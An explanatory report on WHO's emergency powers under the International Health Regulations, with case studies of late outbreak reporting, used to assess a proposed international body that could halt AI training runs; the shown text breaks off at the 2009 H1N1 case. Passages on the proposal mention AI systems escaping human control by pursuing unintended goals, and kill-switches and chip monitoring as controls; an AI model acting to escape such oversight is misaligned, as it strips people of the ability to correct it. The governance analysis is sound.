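# What WHO's emergency powers imply for an international body that could halt AI training

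## WHO's emergency rules and the idea of halting an AI training run

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, can declare an international health emergency. During one, WHO advises governments on travel, trade, testing and treatment, but it cannot make them follow the advice. Some researchers now want an international body with emergency authority over artificial intelligence (AI), including the authority to stop a company or a government from finishing a dangerous new model. No such body exists, but states have spent two decades negotiating WHO's emergency authority and living with the result. Their conduct is some of the best evidence available on how much authority of this kind they will give up.

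### WHO and the International Health Regulations

The *1946 Constitution of the World Health Organization* gives WHO three organs. The World Health Assembly, where every member state has delegates, sets policy. A 34-member Executive Board carries out the Assembly's decisions, and a Secretariat does the daily work. The Assembly appoints the Secretariat's head, the Director-General, who may not take instructions from any government. Even in an emergency, WHO sends aid only when a government requests or accepts it. Most of the world's states are members, but the United States completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and the political influence of its member states.

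The constitution also gives the Assembly an unusual way to make law. An ordinary WHO treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then binds only the members that accept it. On a few technical subjects, including measures against the international spread of disease, the Assembly can instead adopt regulations that bind every member unless it opts out. To opt out, a member must notify the Director-General before a deadline that it rejects the regulations or is making a reservation, which exempts it from part of them.

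The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the main product of this procedure. WHO's *Emergencies* (2019) counted 196 countries as States Parties to the IHR, and Palestine became the 197th in December 2025. A state can be a party without belonging to WHO. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012) names the Holy See and Liechtenstein as such states.

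International rules on disease are older than WHO. At the first International Sanitary Conference, held in Paris in 1851, governments discussed common quarantine measures against cholera, plague and yellow fever. A century later the Assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which added smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. The Assembly renamed these rules the IHR in 1969, and by 1981 it had cut the list back to the original three diseases.

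By the 1990s the rules had little practical effect. According to Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, they covered only three diseases, provided no means of investigating a risk quickly, and relied for information solely on governments, which often failed to report because an alert could hurt them politically and economically. The Assembly asked for a revision in 1995. The SARS outbreak of 2003 made the work urgent, and on 23 May 2005 the Assembly adopted a rewritten text, which took effect in 2007. The new text covers any illness that threatens other countries, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate, and it lets WHO use reports from journalists, charities and anyone else. The Assembly has amended it three times since, most substantially in 2024.

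The central term in the 2005 text is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated international response. Only the Director-General can declare one. An Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominee of the affected state, advises on whether to declare a PHEIC and what to recommend. WHO then issues non-binding advice to states, called temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The 2024 amendments added a higher level of PHEIC called a pandemic emergency.

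### Duties, recommendations and orders

A binding duty is a rule that a state accepts in advance and in general terms. For example, Article 6 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) requires a State Party to notify WHO of any event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), within 24 hours of assessing it. A government that does not report such an event breaks international law, even if nobody punishes it.

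States can choose whether to follow WHO's recommendations. Declining to follow one does not by itself break the IHR, although other articles set conditions on what a state may do instead.

A binding order is a body's decision that a particular state or company must act in a certain way in response to a particular event, with no lawful alternative. A government negotiates the exact wording of a duty before agreeing to it, but accepting binding orders means letting others decide later, in circumstances it cannot foresee. This largely explains why governments accept duties so much more readily. From here on, "halt order" means a binding instruction to stop an AI training run.

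### What a training run is

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. In a training run, a developer feeds huge quantities of data to a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. For a leading model, this computation takes thousands of high-performance chips running continuously for weeks or months, according to Brookings, a US think tank. A run's size is usually measured by its compute, the amount of processing, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It also found that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

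The length of a training run limits how much time anyone has to intervene before it ends. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. The length of the longest runs has since grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a ceiling of roughly nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait, because chips and methods improve so fast that a run started later would overtake the earlier one.

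That leaves months to stop a frontier training run, but much less time to stop a run of a fixed size, such as GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

The hardware is hard to hide because the largest data centres draw as much power as small cities. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their construction through satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at just 86 sites. Amazon built one of them for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.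 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the Chinese site that Epoch AI studied in November 2026, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

A run also needs skilled staff, who watch it and restart it from a saved copy when hardware fails. These saved copies also make a run easy to stop and resume. When an engineer ends the job, the most recent copy of the weights stays in storage, so the developer loses only time. The developer can resume the run later, or move the copy to another building or country and continue there. A halt also doesn't switch off models already in use, because answering users' questions is a separate process called inference. By some estimates that Brookings cites, inference takes 80 to 90% of AI computing power.

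An outside authority would have a harder job than the engineer, because it would have to either instruct the developer and check that the developer obeyed, or gain some control over the chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour controlling the chips. They describe ways to limit who obtains chips, monitor what the chips compute, or shut them off. In July 2025 they judged that data-centre controls, including kill-switches, faced no technological hurdle, but that controls built into the chips lacked even functional prototypes.

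They argue that the ability to halt training is needed because of four dangers: loss of control over AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, misuse by malicious actors, an arms race that ends in war, and extreme concentration of power. They expect all four to be worse if progress is very fast, which could happen once AI systems do AI research themselves, and a halt would give people more time to respond. They would rather intervene during training than afterwards, because it is very difficult to prevent a model's use once its weights have leaked or a developer has published them. They also acknowledge that their proposal would greatly expand international authority over AI development, a drawback that governments are unlikely to overlook.

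The argument for making the body international is that a government that stopped only its own companies would leave foreign competitors free to carry on, and could not be sure that other countries were keeping a promise to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification at its core, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above agreed thresholds, drawing on models from fields such as nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons control. Arms control is a natural model for inspections. WHO has an official who can announce, within days and on incomplete evidence, that an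 event inside one country is a problem for every country, a power that is not central to arms control regimes.

### The four powers

An emergency body can hold up to four separate powers. The table lists them for an outbreak and for AI. In it, "AI incident" means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does, including loss of control during development.

| Power | Over an outbreak | Over AI training |
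|---|---|---|
| To obtain information | Require a government to report cases and answer questions | Require a developer or its government to report large runs and AI incidents |
| To declare an emergency | Determine officially that the outbreak endangers other states | Determine officially that a run or an AI incident does |
| To recommend measures | Advise screening at airports | Advise the developer to pause |
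| To order measures | Close a border by binding instruction | Issue a halt order |

WHO has some power to obtain information. On 31 December 2019, immediately after the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, it asked China for more information (WHO, 2026). The IHR require a State Party to answer such a request within 24 hours, but they do not let WHO send in investigators uninvited. If a government turns down its offer of help, WHO can respond by sharing what it already knows with other states.

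WHO's Director-General has full power to declare a public health emergency of international concern. On 17 May 2026 he declared one over an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the first time a Director-General had done so before convening an Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). He consulted the two countries' health ministers first, as the International Health Regulations require, but he did not need their consent. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

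On 22 May, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) advised the two affected countries to screen departing travellers at every airport, port and ground crossing. It did not recommend that other states suspend flights or refuse entry to people arriving from those countries, and it asked them to report any measure they took that affected international traffic. WHO could ask for nothing stronger, and a government could still ban the flights.

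WHO cannot give governments orders. It cannot close an airport, quarantine a city or lift a country's travel ban, and Article 3 of the IHR affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws. In January 2026, responding to the US withdrawal, WHO said of governments' COVID-19 measures that "the decisions were theirs". WHO had an obvious interest in saying so then, but the legal text supports the claim.

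An example of the power to order a halt has to come from outside health. In December 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran continued. A legally binding order can have no practical effect, so a body that could order a halt to AI training would also need a way to get its orders obeyed.

No worldwide body has a mandate to use any of the four powers over AI training. The UN Security Council can act against threats to international peace and could in theory treat a training run as one, but the United States or China could veto that.

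States seem to have had good reason to let WHO issue binding orders in a health emergency, because infection crosses borders and one country's delay can cause deaths in all the others. Yet in 2005 they kept that power for themselves, and they have not handed it over since. They may never let an outsider give orders on their territory, in which case they would also reject an order to halt AI training. Or they may have objected to what health orders would involve, since closing borders and confining people affects whole populations, while a halt order would apply to a few developers and their data centres.

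## The duty to report an outbreak, and why states report late

WHO runs no hospitals where it could notice a new disease, so it depends mostly on governments to report one. The IHR legally require governments to do so by set deadlines, and give WHO some ways to learn of outbreaks that governments don't report. States have still reported several of this century's most dangerous outbreaks weeks late. An authority over AI training would have a similar problem, because a developer, and perhaps its government, would know about an AI incident before anyone else.

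### The reporting chain

Reporting begins in local clinics. Annex 1 of the IHR requires each State Party to be able to detect more illness or death than is normal for a place, and to report the details immediately to higher health authorities. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report once they receive it.

To decide whether they must tell WHO, officials use a flowchart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions, which in plain words are these, according to Patel and George (2021), in *Updating the International Health Regulations*:

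- Does the event do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary for that place or time?
- Is there a real danger that it will cross borders?
- Is it likely to make other countries restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The last question is awkward for a government, because answering yes means predicting that the report will be expensive. Under the 2024 amendments, as they appear in the Council of the European Union's text, officials must now also run the flowchart for clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, a description that fits the Wuhan outbreak in December 2019.

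The questions leave room for judgement. Patel and George describe a study that gave national reporting officers invented outbreaks and compared their answers with those of experts. Median agreement was 81% on events that required notification but only 55% on those that did not, so officers were more likely to send WHO a needless report than to miss a necessary one. At a WHO consultation, some states were also unsure whether they needed a laboratory diagnosis before notifying, and waiting for one can easily use up the time allowed.

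The 24-hour deadline in Article 6 begins when officials finish the assessment. After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending details such as case numbers, laboratory results and control measures. Together the two deadlines give a state three days to notify WHO after national officials receive a report. They do not limit how long local doctors may take to notice the outbreak, and a government that has not finished its assessment can argue that the 24 hours have not begun. Article 8 partly closes this gap, since a state with too little information to complete the flowchart should still keep WHO advised. In the 2005 text, the word was "may" instead of "should".

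Article 9 lets WHO use unofficial reports of outbreaks. It also asks states to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about dangerous cases that have entered from abroad, so a neighbour may report an outbreak that a country hides. But before WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must ask the government concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the government must reply within 24 hours and include the information it already has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, on site if necessary, but the government can refuse.

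The 2024 amendments slightly strengthened WHO's position when a government declines the offer. The 2005 text said that WHO "may" share what it knows with other states if the risk is serious enough, and the current text says that it "should". Under both versions, WHO has to take the government's views into account and can share only what it has learned without the government's help.

Article 11 gives governments a reason to report early. WHO must generally withhold a state's own notification from other states until the Director-General has declared a PHEIC, WHO has confirmed international spread, local control is likely to fail, or other countries need to act at once. Unofficial reports do not get the same protection. A government that notifies WHO therefore gains some time before other countries react, although a fast outbreak will meet one of these conditions within days.

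These courtesies take time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's member states, contrasted the speed of digital disease surveillance with the "slow and deliberate pace" of the IHR. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel attributed the slow pace partly to the IHR's step-by-step confidentiality and verification rules, and wanted alert systems that work almost instantly.

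### How late the reports are

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examines 347 outbreaks listed in WHO's public bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*. It searches news reports, scientific papers and three outbreak-tracking services for the dates on which each outbreak started, was discovered and became public. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to its discovery, 32 days to the first public report and 49 days to its appearance in WHO's bulletin, which the study treats as a sign that WHO had verified it.

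| Outbreaks | Median days to discovery | Median days to public notice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 32 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| Most democratic quarter of governments | 17 | 23 |
| Least democratic quarter of governments | 10 | 32.5 |

The last two rows show that under the least democratic governments, the typical outbreak was discovered sooner but the public heard about it later. Those governments may have been slower to disclose outbreaks rather than slower to notice them. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across types of government. Their sample also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid so well that WHO never published it.

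They also compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the rewritten IHR took effect. Afterwards, discovery happened at about 1.84 times the earlier rate. The improvement was even larger, about twofold, when they used June 2005 as the dividing line, so the new rules can't explain all of it. Governments' fear after SARS and the spread of the internet probably contributed. The time to public notice did not change significantly, so there is little sign that the IHR made countries announce outbreaks sooner.

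Delays were longer in places with weak governments. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* reported a median of 29 days from onset to detection in the 16 outbreaks with usable dates. Another 30 days typically passed before anyone declared an outbreak.

Many health agencies now use a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one more day, and complete the first response measures within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2023) applied it to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The detection target was met in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but only 27% met all three. The notification target only covers telling an authority inside the country, so a state could meet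 all three targets without telling WHO.

### Three causes of delay

A state may report an outbreak late because it did not know about it, because local officials hid it from their superiors, or because the national government knew and chose not to report it. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Laboratories and training help a state detect outbreaks, but they do not make a government willing to report them. In the best-documented cases, the causes often overlap.

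#### China and SARS, 2002–03

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. Eleven days later, Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans world news for signs of disease, picked up Chinese reports of a flu-like illness. Nobody translated them, according to *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*.

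The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) gives the fullest account of what Chinese officials knew. A team from the health ministry reached Guangdong on 20 January 2003. A week later, national and provincial experts finished a report on the disease. It was marked "top secret", and for three days no official authorized to open it was available. Chinese law treated any infectious disease as a state secret until the ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who spoke out risked prosecution. The ministry told WHO about the outbreak around 7 February, some 83 days after the first case. Guangdong held its first press conference within days.

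Some of this was ignorance. The secret report did not mention that the disease seemed to be highly contagious, so its readers may not have grasped the danger. But the ministry knew enough in January to warn WHO. Chan, Chen and Xu (2010), in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, give a chronology more favourable to Beijing, in which Guangdong informed it only on 8 February. That is hard to reconcile with the arrival of a ministry team in January.

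The government's conduct from mid-February looks much more deliberate. On 14 February the ministry told WHO that the outbreak was under control. On 23 February Guangdong's propaganda officials stopped the press from reporting on it. WHO experts came to China in late March, but the authorities kept them out of Guangdong until 2 April.

Meanwhile, local officials were deceiving the central government. Beijing's city government hid the scale of the city's epidemic from Communist Party leaders for fear of disturbing the March meeting of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the premier chaired a meeting that relied on the ministry's briefing and declared SARS under effective control. The Institute of Medicine account attributes the deception to the incentives of Chinese officials, who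 could lose a promotion over bad news from their district and had no voters or free press to expose them.

On 8 April, a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told *Time* magazine that Beijing was under-reporting its cases. On 20 April the leadership sacked the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the ministry announced nine times as many confirmed cases as the day before, according to Chan and colleagues.

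All three causes were at work, but the national government's silence was probably the main reason WHO knew so little in February and March. *China Confronts 'New World Order'* points out that China had no international legal obligation to report SARS, because the new disease was not on the old regulations' short list of reportable diseases. Articles 6 to 10 of the current IHR are largely a response to this episode.

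#### Guinea and Ebola, 2014

An 18-month-old boy in the village of Meliandou fell ill on 26 December 2013 and died two days later. According to WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015), the head of the village health post alerted district officials on 24 January, after five patients had died quickly with severe diarrhoea. Two teams investigated within three days, the second including staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. They saw bacteria in patients' samples under the microscope and concluded that the disease was probably cholera, which is common in the area.

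On 1 February an infected relative of the boy carried the virus to the capital, Conakry. The health ministry issued its first alert on 13 March, when WHO's regional office suspected Lassa fever. A laboratory in France identified Ebola on 22 March, and Guinea's government notified WHO the same day.

That was 86 days after the first case, almost exactly as long as China had taken to report SARS. The length of a delay is therefore very weak evidence of its cause. In Guinea, there is strong evidence that the government reported late because it did not know it had an Ebola outbreak. Local staff raised the alarm, officials investigated, and the government reported as soon as it had a diagnosis. *Lessons learned for surveillance system strengthening through capacity building and partnership engagement* notes that the country had no functional system of surveillance or alerts at the time and gathered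 disease data largely on paper. WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015) records that infected people had also reached Liberia and Sierra Leone by 23 March without anyone detecting or reporting them.

Guinea's government may still have been obliged to notify WHO sooner, because a cluster of rapid, unexplained deaths would probably have met two of the four Annex 2 criteria in January or February, whatever the disease turned out to be. The government also became less open after the diagnosis. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* cites emails obtained by the Associated Press which suggest that the government was reluctant to acknowledge the full extent of the outbreak. But WHO already knew about the epidemic by then, so this reluctance does not explain the three-month delay.

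#### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

COVID-19 was the first major test of the new reporting rules. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals urgent internal notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices soon leaked online, and the next day the commission announced 27 cases on its website. WHO's office in China found the announcement, and WHO staff elsewhere saw a report on ProMED, a public network for outbreak news, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021), which summarises the Independent Panel's chronology. WHO has since dated its first alerts to 30 December.

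This was far quicker than in 2003. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts the public notice at about 23 days after the first patient fell ill, compared with 87 days for SARS. But WHO had learned of the outbreak from other sources under Article 9, not from a notification by Beijing under Article 6. It formally asked China to verify the outbreak on 1 January. China supplied details of 44 patients on 3 January, although Article 10 requires states to provide the information they already have within a day.

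Much of the delay in December can be explained by the difficulty of recognising a new disease during the winter flu season. The delay in the first half of January is harder to excuse. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* accuses health officials in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, of concealing the epidemic from Beijing. They reported no new cases from 11 to 15 January, while the province's political congress was in session. The official count for Wuhan stood at 41, but one mathematical model estimated that the city had 1,723 cases by 12 January. This gap does not prove concealment, because honest officials would also have reported too few cases when test kits were scarce and doctors initially counted only patients who met narrow criteria.

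Evidence suggests that the national government also withheld information. The Associated Press reported in 2020, from internal documents and recordings, that three state laboratories had each decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. A team in Shanghai published the sequence on 11 January without official permission. The AP also found that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic. Six days later, on 20 January, the respiratory physician Zhong Nanshan told the public that the virus was spreading between people. Because Zhong later served on the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, its criticisms are difficult to dismiss as foreign hostility.

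China rejects the charge. Its National Health Commission (2025), presenting a government white paper on the pandemic, said that the country had been "open and transparent in sharing information" since the outbreak began. Chinese officials point to the regular updates they sent WHO from 3 January and to the genome, which let laboratories abroad build tests within days. Both happened, and both were a real improvement on 2003, but the evidence also supports the claim that Beijing held back the most alarming facts for one or two weeks. How much Hubei had hidden from Beijing in the meantime remains unclear.

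#### Tanzania, 2019 and 2025

Tanzania's government did not cooperate with WHO under the new rules. From 10 September 2019 WHO received unofficial reports that a woman had died of suspected Ebola in Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, and that the authorities had quarantined her contacts. WHO asked the government for information. On 14 September Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola, but it did not say what the woman had died of, and it declined to send samples to an outside laboratory for confirmation.

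On 21 September WHO published all of this, adding that the lack of official information made the risk hard to assess. Publishing was about the strongest step WHO could take. Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to complain. Outsiders never established whether the woman had Ebola, but the government clearly had clinical records and test results that it refused to share.

The second case ended better. On 10 January 2025 WHO received reports from inside Tanzania of suspected Marburg virus disease, a close relative of Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. WHO told other states and then, on 14 January, the public. The health minister responded that samples from the suspected patients had tested negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, with WHO's Director-General beside her, announced a confirmed case. The outbreak killed ten people, the first of whom had fallen ill on 9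 December.

The minister's statement may have been an honest report of early tests, so this case does not prove concealment. But local staff plainly suspected Marburg before the government told WHO anything. The government confirmed the disease ten days after WHO first heard of it, by which time WHO had made its suspicions public.

### Why a government might stay silent

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a government knows about an outbreak and must decide whether to report it. Let R be the loss from the restrictions that other countries will impose once they know, A the value of the help the government will gain by reporting, S the penalty for being caught concealing the outbreak, and q the chance that outsiders will discover it if the government doesn't report it.

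A government that reports pays R and gains A. A government that conceals pays nothing if it is lucky, but with probability q it pays both R and S. It therefore does better to report if

R(1 − q) ≤ A + qS

The left side is the cost the government can expect to avoid by staying silent. The right side is the help it gives up plus the expected penalty. Take R = 100, A = 10 and S = 20. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.3, the left side is 70 and the right side is 16, so the government conceals. If q is 0.8, the left side falls to 20 and the right side rises to 26, so it reports. With these values of R, A and S, the government switches from concealing to reporting at q = 0.75.

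To persuade the government with a discovery chance of 0.3 to report, using punishment alone, WHO would have to raise the penalty S from 20 to 200, because the government has a 70% chance of escaping it. Better detection is more effective because it both makes any penalty more likely and removes the benefit of silence. Even with no penalty, this government would report once the chance of discovery q reached 0.9.

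This is a good reason to think that independent detection may matter more than penalties, particularly for an organisation like WHO. The IHR contain no fine or sanction for concealment, so S consists mainly of embarrassment and lost trust. WHO can do more about q. In October 2026 it launched a strategy (WHO, 2026) that aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. That target looks very ambitious, given that the historical median time to discovery is 20 days.

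The model omits the harm to a government's own citizens if silence lets the disease spread, so real governments should be readier to report than it implies. It also treats the state as one decision-maker, although a city official in Beijing in 2003 faced a personal version of the same calculation, in which R was a lost promotion and q was the chance that the Party's leaders would find out. Nor does the model cover Guinea in early 2014, where the government did not know what it had to report and needed laboratories to find out.

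In the model, discovery also matters only if it convinces others. In 2019 WHO quickly learned of the suspected case in Dar es Salaam, but it could not prove anything without samples, and Tanzania kept denying it. Outbreaks of contagious disease are easier to prove than some other events, because infected travellers eventually reach hospitals in other countries, where governments can test them. An AI incident inside a data centre may not produce any such evidence abroad. Satellites can show that the building exists, but outsiders would need insiders' reports or some access to the computers to learn what had gone wrong.

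South Africa's experience in November 2021 shows that the cost R is real. Its scientists, who ran one of the world's best virus-sequencing networks, noticed an unusual new variant of the COVID-19 virus in samples from Gauteng province. The country reported it to WHO on 24 November, about two weeks after doctors collected the earliest confirmed sample, and announced it publicly the next day. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had already banned flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States, the European Union and many others followed within days.

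WHO had not recommended the travel bans that countries imposed over Omicron, and it did not recommend such bans over Ebola in 2026 either. South Africa's foreign ministry protested that the Omicron bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported anything.

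South Africa's promptness fits the model in one respect. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant, so discovery was almost certain and the country would have gained very little by staying silent. But South African researchers were also used to publishing what they found, and the government probably could not have kept them quiet, so the episode should not be read as a calculation by ministers. A government with fewer laboratories and more control over its scientists could conclude from the bans that it is better not to report. WHO asked countries to lift the bans, but it had no power to reduce the losses that the next state would face for reporting.

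## Who declares an international health emergency, and what the declaration does

Once WHO knows about an outbreak, its Director-General can officially declare it a health emergency that concerns every country. WHO first used such a power during the SARS outbreak, although no rule granted it, and governments wrote the power into law two years later.

### The SARS alerts of 2003

On 12 March 2003 WHO issued a global alert about an unexplained pneumonia. *Why WHO opted for a policy of isolation* (Laurance, 2003) reports that by then the disease was clearly lethal, spreading exceptionally fast, and striking doctors and nurses. Three days later WHO named it SARS and published guidance for travellers and airlines, but did not advise anyone to avoid a particular place. On 2 April it suggested that people postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. It had never given such advice over a disease before,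 according to PBS NewsHour's *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003).

On 23 April WHO extended the advice to Toronto, Beijing and the Chinese province of Shanxi, and planned to keep it in place for three weeks. PBS NewsHour's *SARS-Related Travel Advisory for Toronto Lifted* (2003) reports that Canada protested fiercely about the damage to its economy. After talks with Canadian officials, the Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, announced on 29 April that she was withdrawing the advice for Toronto, but it stayed in place for Hong Kong and the Chinese mainland. According to UN News' *WHO to take Toronto off SARS precautionary travel advisory* (2003), her stated reasons were that Toronto had fewer probable cases, 20 days had passed since the last infection in the wider community, and Canada had given assurances about screening. But 14 of those 20 days had already passed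 when WHO issued the advice for Toronto. Either the advice was harsher than the evidence warranted or Canada's protest hastened its withdrawal, and quite possibly both.

The old regulations did not cover SARS, so WHO had no explicit mandate for these actions. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s Emergency Powers*, trace WHO's authority to a general phrase in its constitution, which makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health work. They doubt that governments had agreed to extend its role so far. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014), in *The WHO’s new emergency powers*, call this extension self-empowerment.

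Governments nevertheless judged the alerts a success. Another 22 countries found their first probable case after the March alert, and all but one had little or no further transmission. Some of those imported cases might have infected nobody anyway, but hospitals that knew what to look for could isolate patients at once.

The 2005 IHR gave the Director-General a clear legal right to do what Brundtland had done in 2003, but also limited it. Brundtland could name any place, on any evidence, for as long as she liked, whereas her successors have to apply a definition, consult the affected state and seek the views of outside experts, and their recommendations expire. Governments had already seen this power used when they approved it. It would be much harder for them to approve a power they had never seen used, as they would have to do for AI.

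### How Article 12 works

The current procedure, as set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), has five steps:

1. The Director-General gathers information, in particular from the state where the outbreak is happening.
2. The Director-General compares the event with the definition of a PHEIC. This means weighing the state's information, the Annex 2 flowchart, any advice from the Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of international spread and of disruption to traffic.
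3. If the event seems to qualify, the Director-General consults the affected state.
4. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee only what to recommend. If the two sides have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether the event is a PHEIC.
5. The committee hears the state and gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

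The fourth step is why the Director-General could declare the Ebola emergency of May 2026 before the committee had met.

The Director-General has a lot of influence over the committee. Each state can put one expert on a standing roster, but the Director-General picks the members for a particular outbreak, mainly from that roster. The Director-General also sets the agenda and proposes the recommendations that the committee comments on, though the members elect their own chair.

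An affected state cannot veto a declaration. It can argue its case, nominate an expert to the committee, and later propose ending the emergency, but it cannot postpone the committee's meeting to prepare its arguments. Disagreeing can delay a declaration by 48 hours, plus however long the committee takes. A state's main leverage is to withhold case numbers and samples, as Tanzania did in 2019, which may leave the Director-General with too little evidence to justify a declaration.

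The definition constrains the Director-General very little, because it is broad enough to fit many outbreaks that were never declared a PHEIC. In the 2024 resolution *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, WHO's member states asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions. Until the 2024 amendments added the pandemic emergency, the Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or not declare one. *Administrative Law Rules and Principles in Decisionmaking of the World Health Organization* (Jansen, 2021) cites critics who wanted a graduated scale.

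### Nine declarations

WHO has declared nine PHEICs since the new IHR took effect in 2007. In the table, "first notice" is the date of the first official report or announcement of the event. Polio and the 2024 mpox outbreak have no such date, because both diseases had been spreading for years.

| Emergency | First notice | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
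| Polio | – | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 22 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 139 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika virus | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, second emergency | – | 14 August 2024 | – |
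| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The median of the seven known intervals is 77 days, though seven cases are too few for a firm estimate. An authority that moved at WHO's typical speed would reach a decision when a training run as long as GPT-4's, about three months, was nearly over.

The shortest interval makes the response look faster than it was, because it counts from laboratory confirmation. By the day after confirmation, the Congolese province of Ituri had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). During the longest interval, the committee considered the outbreak in eastern Congo three times between October 2018 and June 2019. Each time it advised against a declaration, partly because it feared that other countries would respond with travel and trade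 restrictions. Missing information had little to do with the delay. Nothing in the definition of a PHEIC makes the side effects of declaring one a reason not to declare it. More than 1,600 people had died by the time the committee advised a declaration.

### Four disputed decisions

#### H1N1 influenza, 2009

WHO declared its first PHEIC a week after the United States reported a new strain of influenza. On 11 June 2009 WHO also announced a pandemic, which was phase 6 on a separate scale for influenza. The disease turned out to be mild for most people, and critics accused WHO of overreacting.

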